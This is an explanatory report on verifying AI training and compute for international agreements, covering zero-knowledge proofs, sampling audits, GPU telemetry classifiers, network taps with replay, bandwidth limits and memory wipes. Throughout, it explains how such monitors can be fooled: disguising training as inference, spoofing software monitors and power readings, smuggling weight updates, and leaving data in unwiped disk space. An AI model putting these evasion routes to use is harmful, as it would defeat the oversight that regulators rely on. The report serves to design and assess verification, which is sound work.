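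Each sampled entry is a sum, and the program has to check every term. For one of the matrices used in attention, the forward pass and the two matching multiplications in the backward pass have sums of 16,384, 16,384 and 2,048 terms:

(16,384 + 16,384 + 2,048) × 90 × 4,605 ≈ 1.44 × 10^10 constraints

All the operations in a layer come to about 2.1 × 10^11 constraints, and the model's 126 layers to 2.6 × 10^13. The paper assumes that one GPU can prove a million constraints per second, so 1,024 GPUs need

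2.6 × 10^13 / (1,024 × 10^6) ≈ 25,400 seconds ≈ 7 hours

At the paper's price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $14,000. The calculation covers a microbatch of 2,048 tokens, although the paper presents it as the cost of a step. If the 405B run cost $100 million, as assumed, training on 2,048 tokens costs about one cent. Even with the entries sampled, a proof therefore costs about a million times as much as the training it checks.

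Without that sampling, the microbatch would need about 2.2 × 10^17 constraints, or 90 for each of its roughly 2.5 × 10^15 multiplications. The paper gives 5.5 × 10^18, far more than its matrix sizes imply. Sampling the entries reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about 8,600.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design keeps overhead low by having the developer prove only a small part of the training run. They describe the resulting slowdown in training as roughly five orders of magnitude below Baker and colleagues' estimate, but that estimate is for the overhead of proving a whole run.

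### Does sampling make a millionfold overhead affordable?

Some participants in 2026 discussions about verifying AI agreements think zero-knowledge proofs could help check a data center whose operator has promised to run finished models and not train new ones. If the operator sets aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs, and each proof takes a million times as much computing as the original computation, it can prove one output token in every billion. An auditor who picks the tokens to be proved at random will probably catch an operator who falsifies several billion tokens, but will probably miss one who falsifies a few million.

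Each token depends on all the text before it. If the operator also has to prove the computation for 10,000 earlier tokens, the proof takes about 10,000 times as much computation. The operator could avoid this by publishing hashes of the intermediate results the model stores for earlier tokens, then proving only the latest token's computation from those results. But each false computation could then hide much more information, perhaps 30 KB of stored results instead of one token. At that size, a billion false computations could carry 30 TB, enough for fifteen copies of a trillion-weight model in 16-bit form.

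The basic argument also works for pre-training, within limits. The 405B run had about 7.6 billion microbatches of 2,048 tokens. If 5% of them were false, the auditor would again need 59 checks for a 95% chance of detection. The proofs would cost about $850,000, and recovering the states from checkpoints 100 steps apart would add about $300,000. The total is just over 1% of the cost of the run, before counting the slowdown from deterministic training. If only one microbatch in 1,000 were false, the auditor would need about 3,000 proofs, which would cost $43 million.

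Training has a similar problem to the context problem, because each entry in a weight gradient sums contributions from every token in the batch, and late steps of the 405B run had 16 million tokens. Sampling the complete gradient the same way would take about 225 times as many constraints as the paper's estimate, which would keep 1,024 GPUs busy for 68 days. The developer could instead commit to a partial gradient from each of the 128 groups of GPUs that hold a copy of the model, so each sum would cover only about 125,000 tokens. The paper doesn't estimate the resources this would take.

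The paper proposes an audit that costs about $326,000 and consists of 10,000 checks of single operations, at $12 each, and ten checks of complete steps. It calculates that an audit of 1,000 steps would miss a run with 1% false steps only about 0.004% of the time, but estimates that checking that many steps in full would cost up to $14 million.

Checking declared compute takes far fewer samples. Suppose the developer trains on α times as much data as it committed to. Then only a fraction 1/α of the steps use committed data, and a check of the input at a random step exposes the rest. With Q checks, the chance of noticing is

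p = 1 − α^(−Q)

If the developer used twice the declared data, seven checks give a 99% chance of catching it. If it used 30% more than declared, about the margin of error the EU allows, the same chance requires 18 checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit costs $15,000 to $25,000. Extra steps the developer leaves out of the chain would show up only in the network traffic.

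### What exists and what is missing

Nobody has yet run the protocol, even on a small model. The paper's only complete example is a two-layer network worked through by hand. Measurements exist only for the slowdown from deterministic training, on a model with 7 billion weights, and for an early version of the hashing program, which slowed training by 1.6% to 3.3%. The estimate of 2% to 10% total overhead assumes that a better hashing program will slow training by only 0.5% to 1.5%.

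That target looks plausible. The six tables per layer come to about 35 GB for every 2,048 tokens. In a late step of the 405B run, each of the 16,384 GPUs would have about 17 GB to hash. At the hashing speed given earlier, this takes about 0.2 seconds of the six-second step, and the GPU can do it alongside the training.

The seven-hour estimate is less certain. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say their assumed proving speed may be optimistic, and that each multiplication and addition could require 50 to 150 constraints. That range alone puts the time between about four and twelve hours.

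They think a working prototype could be ready in about 36 months (mid-2029) if research groups make progress in parallel on thirteen open problems. The riskiest problem is proving the backward pass. It uses the same basic operations as the forward pass, but nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in the number formats that GPUs use. The paper's target for a first demonstration is a model with a million weights, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. If proving the backward pass turns out to be impossible, the protocol will need a new design.

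The design also covers only dense models, which is a serious gap because many of the largest recent models are mixtures of experts. For these models, the developer would have to commit to the choice of experts for each token, prove that the choice follows from the model's scores for the experts, and use a fixed rule to break ties. The computation needed for the proof depends mainly on the experts in use, so a model like Kimi K2 would need much less than a dense model with as many weights.

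For reinforcement learning, the developer would have to record the random seeds behind the model's answers and prove that the committed model generated them. It would also have to prove the scores, which is fairly simple if a fixed rule assigns them, for example by running tests on code. If another model assigns the scores, the developer has to account for that model's training too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and code, where fixed rules are enough.

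### Proving a model's loss instead of its training

Liang and colleagues' proof covers only the trained model's performance on test texts, not the training process. The auditor and developer first agree on the model's architecture and what to measure, usually the loss. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to do well on them. The developer then runs the texts through the model and proves the result. This takes one forward pass, so the computation required doesn't depend on the number of training steps.

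The proving times are 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on a single A100. Verification takes less than half a second. Liang and colleagues got these figures by timing each type of operation separately, on artificial numbers in tables of the right size, and adding up the results, rather than by timing a complete proof. For some operations, they estimated the time from measurements at other sizes. A full proof could take longer, but the totals are probably the right order of magnitude.

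Committing to the weights takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights. If the time stays proportional to model size, committing to a 405B model would take one A100 between 14 and 16 hours. The developer has to do this only once per checkpoint.

The system that Liang and colleagues call a proof of training doesn't establish what data, method or amount of compute the developer used. The developer could have copied the weights from someone else. It could also commit to one model and release another, unless the auditor can link the two. The proof covers a fixed-point copy of the weights, so the proven loss may differ slightly from the real model's.

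The method suits rules about the finished model, such as a maximum score on a test of dangerous knowledge. Shavit wanted a neutral cluster to compute such scores, but with this kind of proof the developer could compute them on its own machines.

An auditor could also use this protocol to run the memorization tests of Choi and colleagues without seeing any weights. Their samples had about 4.9 million tokens per segment, which would require about 9,600 proofs of 512 tokens each. For a model with 13 billion weights, generating these proofs would take one A100 about two weeks per checkpoint. But both sides see the test texts, so the developer would have to show the auditor part of its training data.

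## Evidence from hardware, networks and compute accounting

Shavit wanted tests that use little compute to establish limited facts about a run, with retraining kept for cases that look suspicious. Much of the evidence for such tests comes from the data center: how many chips it holds, how much power they draw and what data they send each other. This evidence can also help show whether the developer trained something it never declared, which no rerun can do.

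### Compute accounting

A developer can't do more computing than its chips allow. If C chips can each do at most a FLOP per day, then in T days they can do at most

F_max = C × a × T

An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 8.6 × 10^19 per day. For 16,384 of them running for 67 days, the ceiling is

16,384 × 8.6 × 10^19 × 67 ≈ 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on that many chips in about that time, because real training reaches only about 40% of peak speed. The chip count confirms that the declared run was possible, but leaves theoretical room for another run one and a half times as large. If the developer could have used 8-bit arithmetic, the compute ceiling doubles. Power and utilization records can lower the ceiling, for example by a third if they show that the chips sat idle for a third of the time.

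*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a stricter version, in which the developer proves that none of the jobs in its data centers contributed to a forbidden run, and that together these jobs add up to the full capacity of its chips. This would let the developer prove that it did not train a model above some threshold.

Small gaps in such an account can hide large runs. A developer with 100,000 H100s has a capacity of about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP per year. If the auditor can't account for 5% of that, the unexplained capacity could supply 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% of peak speed, enough to train the 405B model more than one and a half times. Honest developers will have gaps too, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and often use less than half of their arithmetic capacity.

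Chip counts and outside power meters exist today and cost very little compared with the chips. The auditor has to trust the meters and the register of chip ownership, since a hidden data center would appear in neither. Compute totals also don't reveal the training data or method. A developer could spend the same 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP training on encyclopedias or on code for breaking into computers. But accounting can trigger a closer look, for example when a developer declares 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the auditor estimates three times as much from the meter readings.

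### Telling training from inference

A busy chip may be training a model or running one for customers. The two workloads leave different physical traces, partly because training adds a backward pass that takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia GPUs report every second, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Collecting these readings doesn't measurably slow the chip and reveals no weights or data. A more detailed profiling method, which the paper uses for comparison, makes jobs take 13 to 54 times as long. The paper's dataset covers 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop model to data-center chips. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, missing about 1% of the training runs and wrongly flagging 3% of the other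 work. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs that only serve customers would produce about 300 false alarms, so a flag can justify an inspection but isn't enough to accuse an operator of hidden training.

The two researchers then tried for five rounds to fool their own classifier, using 20 families of disguise. Its accuracy averaged 92.2% on families left out of its training, but fell to between 43% (worse than chance) and 87% against the hardest disguises. It recognized training spread over several GPUs at least 99.6% of the time. That is encouraging for catching large runs, although the biggest machines tested had only eight GPUs.

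All of this depends on readings that haven't been falsified. A cloud customer can't easily change what the GPU reports to the cloud company, but a developer that owns the hardware could. Rahman and Tajdari assume that some tamper-proof mechanism prevents this, but auditors can't yet assume that one is in place. Meters outside the chip are harder to falsify, but they measure only power and heat, and a participant in a 2026 online discussion reported making a real training job's power draw follow an arbitrary pattern.

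The gap between training and serving is wider in network traffic. In standard training, the copies of a model have to share their gradients at every step, while copies that serve customers don't need to communicate with each other. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) compares the two for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. Its gradients take up 1.34 TB in 16-bit form, so a copy that sends and receives that much every ten seconds needs about 270 GB per second of combined bandwidth. A group of 72 GPUs serving the same model might generate 10,000 tokens per second each, which is only 1.4 MB per second in total at two bytes per token.

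They also measured traffic between two machines with two A100 GPUs each. Training sent between 1 and 3 GB per second from one machine to the other, while text inference sent about 10 KB per second. Image generation had the highest traffic of the inference jobs, peaking at 700 KB per second. Installing simple software monitors like theirs takes about two person-weeks of engineering. But the monitor runs on the developer's own machines, and the two researchers call it "trivially spoofable" in this form. The test also used only four GPUs, far fewer than a production cluster has.

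The gap may shrink as training methods change. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), low-communication methods can spread a run over many sites, each with computing and traffic that look like ordinary non-AI work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried one such method, DiLoCo, in which the machines train separately and combine their results only every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The monitor still detected the run because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 MB per second.

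### Chips that sign a record of their work

Attestation lets an auditor rely on a signature from the hardware instead of the developer's word. The manufacturer places a secret key in each chip. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software being loaded and signs the hash. An auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, then compares the hash with those of approved programs. A secure enclave, which is a protected part of a processor, can do the same for a single program while preventing the machine's owner from reading or altering the program and its data.

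*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists three things that signed certificates could cover: how much computing a chip contributed to a run, what kind of job it was doing, and properties of the model or its training data, such as whether the data includes high-risk content. The third is the most demanding. A signed hash only identifies the program. The chip would also sign for a program that copies in precomputed weights, so someone still has to read the code.

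Signing a hash takes almost no computation. Enclaves add more overhead because the hardware encrypts data on its way in and out. Both features exist in current products, and *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes building on them by linking the signatures of individual components with tamper-evident cameras and access logs, so that outsiders could check how a whole data center is set up and what it runs.

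This may satisfy a company audited by its own government, but a rival state also has to ask who made the chip and who else holds the keys. China, for instance, might suspect that Nvidia would help an American operator forge signatures. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya doubts that inspection can settle such suspicions. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which leaves the layout the same and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

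Purpose-built silicon might help. One idea is to seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, built to an open design, that certifies what the first one does. One estimate is that such silicon would take six to ten years, which would put it in data centers between 2032 and 2036. How much this delay matters depends on what one expects existing chips to do in the meantime. Aarne's approach can start with features of chips already on sale, but it also has their weaknesses. Cankaya wants a system that governments could deploy within weeks or months, and recommends largely abandoning efforts to make AI chips that two rival states both trust.

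### Network taps with sampled replay

Cankaya's alternative is to leave the chips untrusted and watch the cables. The design works as follows:

1. The developer divides its data center into closed units, each with a monitored cable as its only link to the outside. For inference, a unit could be as small as a few hundred chips.
2. A tap on the cable hashes the traffic in small groups of packets and sends the auditor only the hashes. A glass splitter gives the developer an identical copy of the tap's output. The developer can then recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
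3. The developer keeps the traffic itself, along with a list of which hashes belong to which job.
4. Later, the auditor picks hashes at random. The developer feeds the matching traffic into a small group of sealed-off computers inside the same building.
5. At least three computers from different supply chains rerun the job. The developer trusts one, the auditor another and a third party the last. A verdict leaves the room only if they all agree.

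If the developer can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. If it produces the traffic but the rerun gives a different output, the cause could be cheating or a fault, so the two sides need an agreed procedure for finding out which.

Rerunning a large model requires fast chips, but these are too complex for anyone to guarantee that they haven't been compromised. Cankaya therefore puts a small, simple device in charge of each set of chips. The device gives the chips the inputs but not the output that the developer claimed, then compares their output with the claimed one. This prevents a compromised chip from passing the check by copying the claimed output.

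To allow an exact match, the developer must keep much the same records as for replaying a training segment, plus the number of requests in each batch, which changes from moment to moment. With these records, the auditor's computers can imitate the developer's rounding in software, so the auditor doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion weights, using a program he has not optimized for speed.

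Unlike attestation, this approach relies on trust in guards, cables and inspections rather than in chips. It could show which model did each monitored job and what the model produced. But it suits inference much better than training audits, because chips constantly exchange gradients during training. Either the closed unit has to contain the whole training cluster, or the taps have to handle far more traffic, probably by recording random samples of it.

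Cankaya's goal is for the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. His separate cost estimate for the taps assumes that they handle at most about 100 times the expected customer traffic, and he lists the real traffic of AI data centers as an open question. The design also needs physical defenses against secret signals, such as radio waves or patterns in the power supply. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* puts the cost of parts for enclosures, sensors and jamming at less than 1% of the cost of the cluster, or under $10 million for a $1 billion cluster.

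The reruns need little computing, for the same mathematical reason that sampling segments does. If 3,000 random checks all pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the jobs are false, however large the data center is. But in Cankaya's example of a company that answers 17 billion requests a day, 0.1% is 17 million requests. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a developer could do with that many hidden requests. Zero-knowledge proofs might one day replace the sealed computers.

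Some of the parts are already in everyday use. The Frankfurt stock exchange records its traffic with 60 such devices, and telephone companies use taps for lawful surveillance. Two groups have built early taps for AI verification, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives only a schematic of a tap in which processors that aren't mutually trusted check each other's hashes. The design also needs a device that strips hidden messages from the timing and headers of packets, and nobody has yet built one in fixed circuits that an attacker can't reprogram.

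### Ruling out training altogether

An agreement might forbid large training runs while letting companies serve finished models. The auditor then only has to confirm that no large run took place, without reconstructing any. The forecasting group AI Futures Project proposes ways to do this in its Plan A, which combines network limits, memory wipes and replay.

Data centers usually have one network for exchanges between racks of chips and another for requests from outside. Plan A would physically remove the network between racks. The outside network is also fast, so the auditor would have to limit its speed, perhaps to 10 MB per second for each rack. That is enough for a rack's text traffic. But the gradient of a model with a trillion weights takes up 1 TB even at one byte per weight, and sending it would take 28 hours. If a training step normally takes ten seconds, standard training would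 become about 10,000 times slower.

Training methods that communicate less would slow down far less. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was trained on about 20 groups of chips that compressed their updates 146-fold and exchanged them only every 30 steps. The same compression would shrink a trillion-weight model's update from 4 TB to 27 GB, which would take about 46 minutes to send at 10 MB per second. The 30 steps between updates take five minutes, so training would be about 10 times slower instead of 10,000 times. Nobody knows whether the method would work with the thousands of groups that a frontier run would need.

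Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a tighter limit of 1 MB per second for their small test cluster. At that speed, the 100 GB that DiLoCo exchanged would take about 28 hours to send. The standard version of the run sent its 10 TB at 2 GB per second, which took about an hour and a half. All their inference jobs stayed under the limit once they were running, but loading a model exceeded it, so the auditor would have to allow an exception for loading and check the incoming data.

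*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) looks for a property that separates inference from training whatever algorithm the developer uses. It calls a workload compartmentalized if it splits into independent pieces that each need little input, output and computation. Answering a customer qualifies because anyone with the frozen model and its code can reproduce the answer from the customer's text, which takes up about 2 MB even at a million tokens.

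Training doesn't split up this way. Reproducing the final checkpoint of a trillion-token run as a single piece would take about a million times as much input and computation as reproducing that answer. The developer could cut the run into single steps, but each step starts from the weights and optimizer state left by the previous one. These aren't part of the frozen model, so they count as input. For one of today's largest open models, they take up 10 to 20 TB, five to ten million times the 2 MB.

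The auditor would only have to confirm that the pieces are small enough, without seeing the model or reading its code. However, the argument covers frontier training and is weaker for smaller changes to a model. For example, a LoRA adapter with 100 million weights has a training state of about 1.4 GB, only 700 times the size of the long prompt.

Reinforcement learning may be the bigger problem. Much of it consists of generating answers and scoring them, which is inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that a developer could do this part on monitored chips and update the weights on a much smaller hidden cluster. If the monitored chips may run only approved weights, they will keep generating answers with an outdated model unless the developer can smuggle the updates in. Limits on incoming data are therefore as important as limits on outgoing data, but the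 incoming limits are harder to set for models that take video as input.

Slowing the monitored chips further also achieves little beyond a certain point. Plan A's most optimistic estimate is that 0.1% of the world's AI computing might escape monitoring. Once training on the monitored chips is 1,000 times slower, the hidden chips can do as much training as all the monitored ones together.

Bandwidth limits could be among the first of these measures in use. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a company's design brief, presents them as a first stage that leads to taps with replay. The company promises only to make training so expensive that a model ten times the size of today's largest would not be worth attempting, not to make it impossible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that such limits depend on how developers train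 models now, so a new method could make them useless.

### Wiping memory

Low-communication training works only if each rack keeps its training progress between exchanges. If the auditor regularly forces the racks to erase everything and reload an approved model, that progress is lost. Wiping also guards against jobs that leak their results past the taps.

The difficulty is proving that the memory is really empty. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes early tests by an engineering firm. The auditor sends the machine a short seed, from which the machine computes a long list of labels, each a hash of earlier ones:

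L(n) = H(n ∘ L(p_1) ∘ … ∘ L(p_k))

The machine fills its memory with labels, and the auditor asks for some of them at random, allowing one millisecond for each. The firm's processor can compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, but recomputing a missing label takes at least 65,536. A machine that has stored other data in place of some labels will therefore answer late when asked for a missing one.

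Amodo Design estimates from tests on a server with H200 GPUs that wiping one tray of the newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting disks. With disks, it could take more than 24 hours. The 24-hour figure, which others have quoted as the time for wiping a rack, is a projection from a single 1 TB drive. That drive slowed sharply after the first 12 GB and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill, and a GB200 system has 15 TB of storage. Writing to several drives at once might be much faster.

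Even 43-minute wipes take up significant chip time if they have to be frequent. A daily wipe would take up 3% of the chips' time, and between wipes, a rack limited to 10 MB per second could still send out 864 GB, nearly a full gradient for a trillion weights. Wiping every six hours would reduce that to 216 GB but take up 12% of the chips' time, not counting the time to reload the model.

A second problem is that disks contain spare capacity that normal commands can't reach. One reader of the test results calculated that a full wipe could leave more than 100 TB per rack untouched. A contributor to Plan A has suggested keeping all disks outside the monitored racks and reloading approved weights from a separate store after each wipe. The 43-minute estimate would then apply, but nobody has tested this arrangement on a full rack.
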